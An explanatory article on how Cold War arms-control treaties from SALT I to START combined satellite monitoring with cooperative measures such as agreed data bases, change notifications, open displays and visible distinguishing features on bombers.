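# Cooperative measures that strengthen satellite monitoring: data exchanges, open displays and telemetry sharing

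## What could satellites check on their own, and where did they need help?

From the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of agreements limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, and each relied mainly on satellites to check that the other was complying. Satellites did only part of this job well, so the two governments also adopted cooperative measures, which are steps a state takes to make its own forces easier to observe without letting foreign inspectors in. For example, they exchanged lists of weapons and opened the roofs of missile garages on request.

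The observing equipment is known in the agreements as "national technical means of verification", or NTM. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the term covers photo-reconnaissance satellites, radars and electronic listening posts that work from outside the other country's territory. Both countries would run this equipment even without a treaty, because it also supplies military intelligence.

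### The weapons and the treaties

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from an underground silo or a vehicle on land and can reach one superpower from the other. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from a tube in a submarine's hull. A heavy bomber is an aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs or cruise missiles over intercontinental distances. A ballistic missile's warheads travel in re-entry vehicles, which protect them as they descend through the atmosphere. Some missiles carry multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which the missile can send to separate targets.

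The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in May 1972, known together as SALT I: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which covered defences, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers. SALT II, signed in June 1979, set equal ceilings for both sides. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote. The treaty never took legal effect, but both governments undertook to observe it. In May 1986 President Reagan announced that SALT limits would no longer guide American decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of shorter-range missiles and brought large numbers of inspectors onto American and Soviet soil. START I, signed in 1991, cut strategic forces, which SALT had only capped, and expired in December 2009.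 The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a ceiling of 2,200 deployed warheads for the end of 2012 but had no verification provisions. New START, in force from February 2011, restored a reduced version of START's checks. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped carrying out those checks, the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) notes that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits on either arsenal. In November 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for early talks with the United States and China, according to RT's *Рябков* (2026).

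### Why SALT I limited launchers

Until 1970 the United States officially held that any arms agreement needed some form of on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union usually called an excuse for espionage. Satellites offered a way to check compliance without inspectors, and they improved quickly. The first American photo-reconnaissance satellites, in 1960, could at best distinguish objects about eight metres across. *Breakout Warning* (Perry, 1977), a top-secret study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that the government released in 2025, puts the figure for 1970 at about 45 centimetres. The agency had argued since 1965 that satellites could check limits on the number and kinds of missile launchers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed in 1968 because they doubted that anyone could show that satellites would catch a violation early enough for a response. That August the National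 Security Council accepted the agency's premise but still asked negotiators to seek inspections of ambiguous sites. In 1970 the Soviet side rejected every inspection proposal, so verification would have to rely on satellites.

What satellites could see largely explains what SALT I counted. A silo is a large hole in a fixed place that takes a long time to build, and submarines are built in a few known shipyards. A finished missile can be stored in a shed, and its warheads are hidden under the nose cone. So the Interim Agreement (text in Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972) banned starting construction of new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. It also capped submarine missile tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. It did not limit the number of missiles in storage or the number of warheads on each missile.

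American officials said they left MIRVs out because of verification, and they were right about the technical problem. Perry (1977) wrote in *The Faces of Verification* that the ability of NTM to tell a missile with MIRVs from a similar one with a single warhead was "nonexistent". But verification was probably not their only reason. The United States had tested MIRVs about five years before the Soviet Union, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, and a ban would have ended that lead. Warhead numbers kept growing under the launcher ceilings.

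A launcher's size also gave only a rough indication of the size of the missile inside it. The two sides agreed not to enlarge silos by more than 10–15 per cent, and the United States hoped that this would stop the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones. The Soviet Union then fitted a much larger missile, the SS-19, into slightly enlarged silos of the older SS-11. This circumvented the safeguard the United States thought it had obtained, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979). Soviet negotiators had refused to agree on a definition of a heavy missile, so the Americans had only their own unilateral statement. Satellites could measure the silos well enough, but silo width did not determine missile size as closely as American planners had assumed.

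Even so, START still counted launchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* explains that each deployed launcher counted as holding one missile, even when it was empty. An analyst who found a launcher in a photograph therefore did not have to work out whether it held a missile.

### Two duties that made satellite checking possible

Both SALT I agreements obliged each party not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. The ban on interference mattered because the legality of spy satellites had been disputed. As late as 1960, Soviet spokesmen called satellite intelligence collection unlawful. After 1972, a party that blinded or destroyed a reconnaissance satellite used for verification would be breaking a treaty. Perry thought open interference would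 itself be proof that arms control had failed, but he worried more about interference that looked like an accident.

The protection was ambiguous because it covered only NTM used in line with "generally recognized principles of international law", a qualifier that came from the Soviets, and neither agreement defined NTM. Soviet negotiators explained informally that satellites were acceptable but that flights by the U-2 spy plane, one of which Soviet forces had shot down in 1960, were espionage. The Americans did not ask how the Soviets distinguished the two. By then the sharpest American satellite, GAMBIT, was taking pictures of roughly U-2 quality, so Moscow could have declared it a spying device outside the treaty's protection. Perry judged this unlikely, but the text did not rule it out.

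The duty not to conceal did not require either side to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. A shipyard that already worked under cover could continue, which is presumably why the American delegation put on record its concern about submarines at berth or fitting out. START extended the duty to missile test ranges and kept exemptions for weather shelters and for normal cover practices at ICBM bases.

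Some evidence suggests that the duty not to conceal had some effect. Soviet concealment spread after 1972, and the United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body for compliance questions. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the expansion then stopped, though existing practices mostly continued. The committee also found that SALT II would still permit measures short of "deliberate concealment" that could interfere with monitoring, though without a treaty the Soviet Union would be free to hide anything.

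### What photographs left open

Even when both sides kept to these duties, a satellite was not always overhead. In 1977 GAMBIT was due to spend about 120 days a year in orbit and HEXAGON, which photographed wide areas in less detail, about 180. For 60 to 90 days a year neither was in orbit. Cloud covered 60 per cent of the Soviet Union on average, and the cameras needed the sun well above the horizon. Soviet trackers also learned to tell the two satellites apart, and crews covered some equipment when GAMBIT passed over that they left out for HEXAGON. Once, GAMBIT flew in HEXAGON's usual orbit and photographed things that the Soviets had previously hidden from it. KENNEN, a newer satellite that entered service in 1977 and sent its pictures down almost at once, was expected to close much of the gap in coverage, but it could do little about night or cloud.

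Roofs were a harder obstacle because the Soviet Union had many light-industry buildings, some large enough to hide almost any activity short of a field test. Analysts could also misread a clear picture. American satellites photographed the construction of underground grain stores for several years, but no analyst worked out what they were until émigrés supplied the clue.

Some weapons looked too similar for satellites to tell apart reliably. The SS-20, an intermediate-range mobile missile, shared components with the SS-16, an ICBM, and Perry warned that adding a third stage would turn an SS-20 into an intercontinental weapon. SALT II dealt with the problem by banning the SS-16. Before START, the United States also did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built, and feared that some would never be counted. A missile's outward size does not show how many warheads it can carry,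 how accurate it is, or how quickly a crew could reload its launcher. Cruise missiles were even harder to assess, because another 15 or 20 centimetres of fuselage, filled with fuel, could double their range.

The measures that later treaties used against these gaps line up roughly as follows.

| What a satellite could not settle | Measure that addressed it |
|---|---|
| What is under a roof | Display in the open, on request |
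| Which of two similar weapons it is | Visible differences built into the weapons |
| How many missiles are in store | Agreed data base, with serial numbers for mobile missiles |
| What a missile can carry | Access to telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits in test flights |
| What moved between passes | Notifications of movements and other changes |

People at the time disagreed about how much the gaps mattered. In *SALT II*, a paper for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, Milburn and Watman (1979) argued that a cheat would have to hide a new weapon through every stage of research, development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each of the last four stages, its chance of missing all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. This calculation holds only if the four chances are independent, and a government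 that plans its work around known orbits makes all four stages harder to notice together. Milburn and Watman also wrote that the satellites then in service had radar that could see through cloud. Two years earlier Perry, who had access to the secret programme, had written that such radar might arrive in the late 1970s or early 1980s.

There was little dispute that satellites were better at counting weapons than at determining their characteristics. Perry thought American satellites could verify the agreements then in force, as long as nobody interfered with them and concealment did not get worse. He did not think they could guarantee warning of a breakout, in which a state quickly exceeds the limits with weapons it has already built and hidden. The Senate committee expected the United States to monitor most of SALT II's counting rules with high or high-moderate confidence. It thought limits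 on the quality of weapons would be far harder to monitor, and it had only low confidence in monitoring a few provisions.

### Cooperative measures are not inspections

The Congressional Research Service sometimes counts inspections among cooperative measures, but it helps to separate the two because they require different things of the observed state. In an inspection, foreign officials enter a facility and look at the object itself. In a cooperative measure, the host does something on its own territory, such as moving a launcher into plain view, and the other side watches from outside with the equipment it already has.

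This made cooperative measures easier to accept for a government that regarded inspectors as spies. In an early case, according to 1975 press reports that Perry cites by way of a RAND colleague, the United States accepted MIRVs on some of the large SS-18 missiles after the Soviet Union committed to displaying the special handling equipment for them beside their silos, where satellites could photograph it. SALT II contained several such measures, and its statement of principles for the next round of talks said that more might follow.

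Most of these cooperative measures are of little use without good satellites, since a display helps only if somebody can photograph it. They also depend on the treaty that requires them. When it lapses, the satellites keep flying, but the monitored country no longer has to open or report anything.

### From a photograph to a verdict

Collecting pictures is only one stage of verification, the process by which one country judges whether another is complying with a treaty. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes five stages: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. In the case of a fresh excavation at a Soviet missile base in the 1970s, the treaty language establishes that a new fixed launcher begun after 1 July 1972 would be a violation. Monitoring produces the photographs. In analysis, specialists compare them with other evidence to decide whether the hole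 is a silo or something else, such as a bunker for a launch crew. Evaluation is a political judgement about whether the activity breaks the agreement and how much that matters. Resolution is the government's response, which can be to ask for an explanation, change its own forces or, in the extreme, leave the treaty. Cooperative measures help mainly with analysis, because they leave specialists with fewer ambiguous pictures to argue over.

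How much help satellites needed also depended on the standard of verification. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration thought this too lax because it believed the Soviet Union would break rules even where it gained no military advantage. Its standard of "effective" verification also covered those lesser violations, so that Washington could at least respond politically. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, this meant emphasizing on-site inspection in practice, and the administration judged that SALT II fell short.

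The two standards were closer than they seemed in the debate over them. When Paul Nitze, a Reagan adviser and negotiator, defended the INF Treaty in 1988, he claimed high but not perfect confidence that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force undetected. This was nearly the same test used in the 1970s. Many critics had a different concern, which satellites and open displays could not address. They expected the United States to detect violations but not respond, because it would lack either the forces or the political will.

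## What did an agreed data base add to what satellites had already counted?

The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers without stating how many either side had. When Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, their negotiators also signed a Memorandum of Understanding (MOU) recording how many weapons of each limited type the two countries had on 1 November 1978. Each delegation then declared its own figures for the day of signature. These lists formed an agreed data base, which was to be the starting point for all later checking.

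| Category | US, Nov 1978 | US, June 1979 | USSR, Nov 1978 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 573 | 156 | 156 |
| of these, equipped for long-range cruise missiles | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

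All the land-based launchers were fixed. Three further categories, for ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, stood at zero on both sides.

Little in this table can have surprised American intelligence. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978) include a government report that judged the coming treaty adequately verifiable. That judgement was based mainly on what American equipment could detect, and not at all on trust or Soviet intentions. So the data base was useful only if it added something to the count the United States already had.

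The agreed data base gave both sides an undisputed starting point for reductions. SALT II capped each side's launchers and heavy bombers at a combined total of 2,400, dropping to 2,250 from 1981. When the treaty was signed, the Soviet total was 2,504 and the American total was 2,283. To meet the lower ceiling, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 33.

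Comparing the two dates also shows that the Soviet Union was putting more capable missiles into a force of constant size. Between November and June, its total number of launchers stayed the same, but 32 more ICBM launchers and 16 more submarine tubes moved into the MIRV categories.

Even a table this short was a concession for Moscow. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Sidney Graybeal, a former American member of the Standing Consultative Commission, described secrecy as "a national asset to the Soviets". He said that American officials had learned this at a 1958 conference on surprise attack, and that the Soviets expected something in return for giving up any significant part of it. In 1979 they gave up fairly little. The data base contained no locations and no breakdown by missile type, and it did not cover missiles in storage. It also left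 out the Backfire, a bomber whose range the two governments disputed. Brezhnev dealt with the Backfire in a separate written statement to Carter, and also confirmed that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. Carter called the commitments in the statement essential to the treaty.

The arrangements for updating the data base were also modest. Under SALT II (1979), the commission was to maintain it, and the two sides would report and discuss changes in ten categories at each regular session. The commission had held only fifteen sessions by the summer of 1979, two or three a year, so the other side might not hear of a change for months. The treaty never entered into force, so the duty to update never became binding.

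### Why a stated number helps

Suppose American analysts have counted 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers. Without a Soviet figure, they cannot know whether they have found them all, because later photographs might show another. Once the Soviet Union has signed a statement that it has 1,398, they can test that claim, and one confirmed extra launcher is enough to refute it.

The comparison also tests the satellite count. If American analysts had counted 1,350 launchers and the Soviet delegation had declared 1,398, the analysts would have learned that they were missing some. A state has little reason to declare weapons it doesn't have when they would count against its quota, so a declaration higher than the satellite count is usually good evidence that the count is too low.

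A declaration also limits what the declaring state can say later. If an American satellite found a Soviet launcher in a forest and there was no agreed list, the Soviet Union could reply that the launcher was old and that the United States had miscounted. After a declaration, it would have to explain why its own signed figure left the launcher out, and the dispute would be about that document rather than the quality of American photographs.

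SALT II only partly achieved this, because it listed totals without locations. If an American analyst found an unfamiliar silo, the Soviet side could say it was one of the 1,398 listed. To prove a breach, the United States would have had to count 1,399 at the same time. A list of locations removes this difficulty, since a single launcher at an unlisted location contradicts the list.

### Agreeing on what to count

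Two governments can count honestly and still reach different totals, because a photograph does not show whether a retired launcher still counts or when a submarine under construction starts to count. The SALT II negotiators had to settle such questions before they could agree on any figures, and the statements attached to the treaty record their answers.

A Soviet analyst could have photographed 177 old American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles, which were out of service and partly dismantled. Adding them would have raised the American ICBM total from 1,054 to 1,231, but the parties agreed to leave them out. Another 31 Soviet Myasishchev aircraft served as tankers but were of a type also used as a heavy bomber. The Soviet Union agreed to make them visibly different from the bombers within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The parties also excluded the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine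 aircraft, by name.

At the Soviet missile fields of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the parties counted every ICBM launcher as a launcher for missiles with MIRVs, so American analysts did not have to work out which silos held which missile.

The two sides also had to match their names for the same aircraft. American officials used "Bear" for what Moscow called the Tupolev-95 and "Bison" for the Myasishchev. The treaty listed both names for each aircraft so that nobody could later claim to have meant a different one.

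SALT II also set when weapons began to count. A submarine's missile tubes counted from the start of its sea trials, and most other weapons counted once they left the building where workers had finished assembling them. A satellite has some chance of photographing these events, whereas the day a weapon becomes ready for use is usually invisible from above. START later made submarines count earlier, from the launch of the hull.

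Under SALT I, the United States raised eight compliance questions with the Soviet Union, and Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he considered four of them the most important. One concerned underground launch-control facilities that American analysts thought might be missile silos. If the Soviet Union had provided a list of its control centres, the analysts could have compared it with their photographs from the start. START required each side to give the coordinates of every silo it used as a launch control centre. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* notes that a separate exchange of letters set out how to verify that neither side turned one into a launcher.

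### START's list of weapons and places

START's MOU was far more detailed. It had ten annexes and linked weapons to individual bases, factories, storage sites, repair shops and test ranges. Separate annexes covered the technical characteristics of missiles, heavy bombers, and long-range nuclear cruise missiles carried by aircraft. The last annex specified what the accompanying photographs and site diagrams had to show. The Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness*, a Russian account of the treaty, points out that even close allies such as the United States, Britain and France did not share this much with each other.

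The table below shows the main totals as of 1 September 1990. The last column gives the limit that each side had to meet seven years after the treaty took effect.

| Category | United States | Soviet Union | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| Warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | 6,000 |
| of these, on ballistic missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 4,900 |
| Heavy ICBMs | 0 | 308 | 154 |
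| Throw-weight of missiles, in tonnes | 2,361.3 | 6,626.3 | 3,600 |

Throw-weight is the weight that a missile can deliver after its main stages have burned out.

The first row is very close to the 1979 totals, although the two treaties did not count in exactly the same way. But the Luxembourg Forum observes that neither SALT agreement stopped the superpowers from increasing their warheads to between 10,000 and 11,000 each by 1990. A data base of only launchers and bombers would not have shown most of this growth.

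Satellites could not count warheads directly. At a November 1977 hearing printed by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Senator John Glenn told Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that a missile might release four or five warheads in a test and still have room for 50 or more. Vance replied that a government would take a terrible risk by relying on a system it had never tested.

Satellites could not count the warheads inside missiles, so the parties to START agreed in the treaty's memorandum of understanding (MOU) how many warheads to attribute to each existing type of missile. Analysts could then multiply that number by the number of launchers. The 308 Soviet heavy ICBMs, at ten warheads each, counted as 3,080 warheads. If satellites confirmed the number of silos, they also confirmed the number of warheads under the treaty's rules, though not the number actually loaded.

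START deliberately attributed fewer warheads to bombers than they really had. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones as eight, whatever the aircraft could carry. According to the US government's analysis of the treaty, the bombers almost certainly had more weapons than the data base attributed to them. The START totals are therefore a sound basis for checking compliance but a poor estimate of how many warheads existed.

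### Keeping the list current

A list of weapons goes out of date quickly, so the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* required each side to keep its data current. Within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force, each side had to supply a complete new set of figures, accurate as of the day of entry into force. After that, it had to send a full update within 30 days of the end of every six-month period. It could skip some of the annexes if nothing in them had changed, but it had to say so explicitly.

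The fresh data exchange when START took effect proved more important than the negotiators could have known. The Soviet Union collapsed a few months after signing the treaty, and Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited its strategic weapons. START did not take effect until December 1994. The Luxembourg Forum reports that by then the former Soviet force had shrunk from about 10,000 warheads to about 7,000. An analyst who compared photographs from 1995 with the September 1990 figures would have found thousands of warheads missing for reasons unrelated to cheating.

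Between the six-monthly updates, each side had to report any change in the data within five days. The notice gave the type, number and location of the weapons and the date of the change, plus a serial number for mobile missiles. If a weapon was lost in an accident, its owner had to report roughly where and when it happened and, if known, how. A side that started digging a new silo had five days to report its coordinates and the type of missile it would hold.

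Some notices had to come in advance, so analysts knew what to expect before satellites detected it. A side that planned to build missiles at a factory it had not previously declared had to say so at least 90 days before the first missile left. Most other new facilities required 30 days' notice. By 1 February each year, both sides had to state how many deployed weapons of each type they planned to have at the end of the year, and they had to give 30 days' warning before exceeding any of those numbers.

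The messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two permanently linked offices in Washington and Moscow. Under Article VIII of START, the receiving centre had to acknowledge each notice within an hour. All times were in Greenwich Mean Time. These rules were meant to prevent disputes about when a message arrived or which day it referred to, because such disputes would make a five-day deadline hard to enforce.

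The Luxembourg Forum counted 152 types of notification under START. Under SALT II, by contrast, the other side would have learned of a change in the data base at the next session of a commission that met a few times a year.

### What stayed out of public view

SALT II's totals were public, but the commission that was to update them met in private. Its rules allowed publication of its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that this privacy conflicted with the American preference for openness but had made the exchanges more candid. Graybeal added that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous case before outsiders concluded that one of them had violated the treaty. He also pointed out that a commissioner could not stop either government from publishing.

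Under START's more precise rules, either side could publish the September 1990 data and the accompanying photographs, but the two had to consult each other before releasing later data. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* sorted notifications by how soon the governments could release them, with some releasable after three months.

Coordinates and site diagrams went into a separate agreement, which the two foreign ministers signed on the same day as the treaty. Neither side could publish its contents without the other's consent, and the United States classified the whole document. Each diagram showed a site's boundary and its road and rail entrances to scale, with reference points whose coordinates were known. For a missile base, the U.S. State Department's *Annex J to the MOU* also required a simplified map of the major roads between the maintenance area and the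 places where launchers stood. An analyst could use this map to decide where to look for missiles on the move.

The treaty did not explain why the coordinates went into a separate agreement, but its structure suggests that the two governments wanted to exchange them without making them public. The MOU was an integral part of the treaty, and both governments intended to publish much of it. They probably had little to hide from each other about their silos, which satellites had photographed for years. Exact positions and entrances would have been more useful to a third country or a saboteur.

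Independent researchers could check the published totals for consistency, but they could not compare the official list of sites with their own pictures because the list was secret. The public therefore had to rely on governments to report any mismatch.

Some of the confidential coordinates were accurate only to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, and a minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres. If two declared places lay within a minute of each other and looked the same in photographs, an analyst could not tell which entry referred to which place. The receiving side could then send a query, and the other side had 15 days to supply more precise coordinates or explain how to tell the places apart.

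### An invented example: one base, three sources

This example applies START's rules to an invented base. In its update for 1 January, a country declares 40 silos at the base for a missile with six attributed warheads, for a total of 240. It also lists three other silos as launch control centres and six spare missiles in a storage building. On 12 March it sends notice, with coordinates, that digging for another silo began on 8 March.

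On 20 March a satellite photographs the base in clear weather. An analyst counts 44 silos or excavations, four more than the number of launchers in the declaration. Three of the extra four are at the coordinates of the control centres and the fourth is at the position given in the March notice, so the count agrees with the documents. The new silo will count toward the country's total only once workers have finished digging and poured the concrete, or twelve months after digging began, whichever comes first.

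Other mismatches might appear in the same photograph.

| What the analyst sees | Innocent explanation | What would make it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| A silo stands empty | Crews have removed the missile; the silo still counts as loaded | Nothing, because the total does not change |
| A missile lies beside a silo | It counts as still being inside | The silo already holds another missile, and no stored missile in the data accounts for this one |
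| One silo fewer than declared | The owner destroyed it less than five days ago | No notice arrives after five days |
| A fourth apparent control centre | It is some other kind of underground structure | It has a launcher's door and fittings but is not on the list |

Another photograph, taken on 10 May, shows a 45th hole that was absent from a clear picture taken on 20 April. The analyst cannot yet report a breach, because the hole might be for a water tank, and if digging began on 9 May, the country has until 14 May to send its notice. Digging cannot have started later than 10 May, so a notice about a silo would be overdue by 16 May. If later pictures show workers fitting a silo door and the country has still not sent a notice, the analyst can rule out both innocent explanations.

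The breach is then clear even if the country remains far below its overall limit of 1,600 missiles and bombers. The duty to declare lets the other government present a photograph and coordinates and point out that it received no notice, whereas a single extra silo would otherwise be just another item in an intelligence estimate. Milburn and Watman argued in *SALT II* that how a government answers such a question is also evidence about its intentions.

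The satellite cannot count the six spare missiles, however, because it shows only the roof of the storage building, which looks the same whether there are six missiles under it or sixteen.

### Can a false declaration match everything a satellite sees?

A government that wants to cheat can use this gap. It knows roughly which of its weapons the other side has photographed, because it can track the satellites and infer from the other side's questions some of what they have noticed. It can declare those weapons accurately and leave out the ones under roofs, so that the declaration matches every photograph. This match may make analysts more confident than they should be, since accurate data on silos are no evidence of what a storage shed contains. Something similar happened with the INF Treaty, when Soviet-made SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe turned out to be missing from the declared data.

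START supplemented satellite monitoring with on-site inspections. Inspectors could visit declared sites to check the data base's initial figures and later updates. They also had the right to look for secret assembly of mobile missiles at certain other sites. But most inspections checked entries in the data base, and a weapon at a site that had never been listed was much harder for inspectors to reach.

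The usual reply to the objection is that a government that lies in a data base has to keep the lie consistent for years. START lasted fifteen years, so each side had to supply about 30 six-monthly updates, along with yearly plans and a notice for every reportable change. A government hiding ten missiles would have had to leave them out of all these documents and make its false figures agree with the missile production, transport and destruction that the other side could observe.

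If each six-month period carried a 5 per cent chance of exposing a false number, and the chances were independent, the lie would have about a 21 per cent chance (0.95^30) of surviving all 30 periods. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and independence is a generous assumption, because a missile that stays in a sealed shed produces no new evidence and its owner can repeat the same false number every six months at almost no risk.

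The reply is much stronger for weapons that a country keeps in use. Missiles in service need maintenance, trained crews and transport, and each of these activities can produce evidence that contradicts the list. The 1978 government report in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee briefings said that the chance of detecting cheating under SALT II rises markedly as a country violates more provisions at once. The report added that a chance of detection slightly below 50 per cent, which American analysts would call low confidence, would probably look like a high risk to a Soviet planner.

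This deterrent depends on how much the planner fears being caught, and the report assumed a cautious planner. The Soviet collapse added a risk that no planner in 1979 would have considered. Four new governments would have inherited any false entry in the Soviet data of 1990, and some had no obvious reason to keep it secret.

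## How can weapons be built so that a satellite can tell them apart?

A declared total of 156 Soviet heavy bombers was useful only if American analysts could tell which aircraft it included. This was hard because air forces adapt one airframe to several jobs. The Soviet Union flew the Myasishchev as both a bomber and a refuelling tanker, and its Tu-142 submarine hunter looked much like the Tu-95 bomber. Only some American B-52s carried long-range cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft with a warhead.

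SALT II counted these aircraft differently. An ordinary heavy bomber counted only toward each side's overall limit, which was 2,250 from 1981. A bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres also counted toward a smaller limit of 1,320, which included launchers of missiles with MIRVs. Tankers and patrol planes counted toward neither limit, so a government that passed off a bomber as a tanker could keep an extra missile.

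### Counting an aircraft unless it looks different

Under the agreed statements to SALT II, every aircraft of a listed bomber type counted as a bomber unless its owner had made it visibly different. If American analysts could not tell a Myasishchev tanker from a Myasishchev bomber, the tanker counted toward the Soviet limit. This gave the Soviet Union a reason to make its tankers distinguishable.

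The statements used two standards for distinguishing aircraft. A functionally related observable difference (FROD) is a visible feature that shows whether an aircraft can perform a particular mission. A tanker might have a FROD if its builders had replaced the bomb bay with fixed fuel tanks and the change was visible from outside. National technical means had to be able to verify any FROD, and the parties could help with cooperative measures, such as parking the aircraft in the open. An externally observable difference only has to be visible, so a bump on the fuselage would be enough even if it had no effect on the missions the aircraft could fly.

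| Aircraft | What the difference had to show | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 31 Myasishchev tankers | They could not act as heavy bombers | Functionally related |
| B-52, B-1, Tu-95 and Myasishchev bombers without long-range cruise missiles | They were not the cruise-missile version | External difference sufficient |
| Other bombers of a type that also carried such missiles | They could not do the same job | Functionally related |
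| Up to 16 aircraft a side for testing cruise missiles | They differed from similar aircraft that could not carry them | Functionally related |
| Tu-142 patrol planes | Nothing, because the treaty excluded them by name | None |

The treaty does not explain why existing heavy bombers got the easier standard, but cheating with them would have mattered less. A B-52 that secretly carried cruise missiles would still count towards the 2,250 limit, while a bomber disguised as a tanker would not count towards any limit. It would also have been hard to prove that an ordinary B-52 could not carry cruise missiles, since the Air Force was about to fit them to aircraft of the same model.

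Removing a bomber from the smaller quota was harder than keeping it out in the first place. A B-52 that had never carried cruise missiles could stay out because it lacked an external mark, but one that had carried them apparently needed a change showing that it no longer could. The two sides agreed to base the procedures for removing converted bombers from the count on functionally related differences, though they still had to write those procedures.

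### The B-52's wing roots

The United States marked its cruise-missile B-52s with a "strakelet", a rounded fairing where the front of the wing meets the fuselage. Air University's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* puts the cost at about $0.5 million per aircraft in 1980, out of $11.5 million for the whole conversion. It calls the strakelet a functionally related difference, but "external difference", which was all the treaty required for a B-52, is a better description because the strakelet had nothing to do with whether the aircraft could launch a missile.

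The strakelet stayed on the wing whatever the aircraft was carrying, so it was a better distinguishing mark than the missile-launching equipment would have been. Each B-52 carried twelve cruise missiles on two pylons under its wings. Ground crews stored each pylon with its six missiles attached so that they could mount them quickly, and a satellite might photograph the bomber while the pylons were off. The Air Force also planned to put eight more missiles on a rotary launcher inside the fuselage, where no satellite could see them.

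Only the B-52G needed strakelets to mark its cruise missile carriers. In 1981 the Air Force cut the number of B-52Gs it would convert to carry cruise missiles from 172 to 105, according to *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), a letter from GAO, Congress's audit office. The rest were to take over a conventional bombing role, so the fleet would contain two versions of the same aircraft. The Air Force planned to equip every B-52H for cruise missiles. According to the aviation site AirVectors, the B-52H needed no strakelets because all of them were carriers and their engines already distinguished them from the B-52G.

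The United States could easily have left the strakelet off a B-52G that carried cruise missiles, making it look like a bomber outside the smaller quota. But if a Soviet satellite had photographed an unmarked B-52G with cruise missiles under its wings, a missing strakelet would no longer have distinguished the two versions. The Soviet Union could then have argued that all 67 unconverted B-52Gs should count as carriers. The United States would have risked losing 67 places in the quota to hide one aircraft.

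A functional difference is harder to fake than a difference in appearance. Suppose a tanker is distinguished from a bomber by the fuel tanks that fill its bomb bay. A government could disguise a bomber by fitting the same tanks, but the aircraft could then no longer carry bombs there. The government could still imitate only the tanker's exterior, so the distinguishing feature has to be one whose function an analyst can judge from a photograph.

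The count depended on a bomber's equipment, so no one had to see a missile. In November 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded the SALT II limit by deploying its 131st cruise-missile B-52. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* reported that the aircraft had fittings for twelve missiles but carried none. Since this one bomber broke the combined limit of 1,320, the United States must have had 1,190 launchers for missiles with MIRVs. It had made room for earlier bombers by dismantling old submarines and their missile tubes.

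The Pentagon considered the bomber deployed when it landed at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas. Under the treaty, a converted bomber counted once it left the workshop. This one had left its hangar in San Antonio days earlier, and Soviet satellites could presumably see it then. The difference had no practical effect because the treaty was no longer guiding American policy by that time.

### Patrol planes, tankers and the Backfire

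Variants of the Bison and the Bear raised the same problem, but the treaty required new features only on the Myasishchev (Bison) tankers and no modification to the Tu-142, a relative of the Tu-95 (Bear). The exemption covered the Tu-142 only in its "current configuration", for anti-submarine warfare, and set no precedent for other aircraft. The Soviet Union could improve the Tu-142 as a submarine hunter, so an analyst who saw a new bulge or antenna on one would have had to decide whether the treaty still exempted it.

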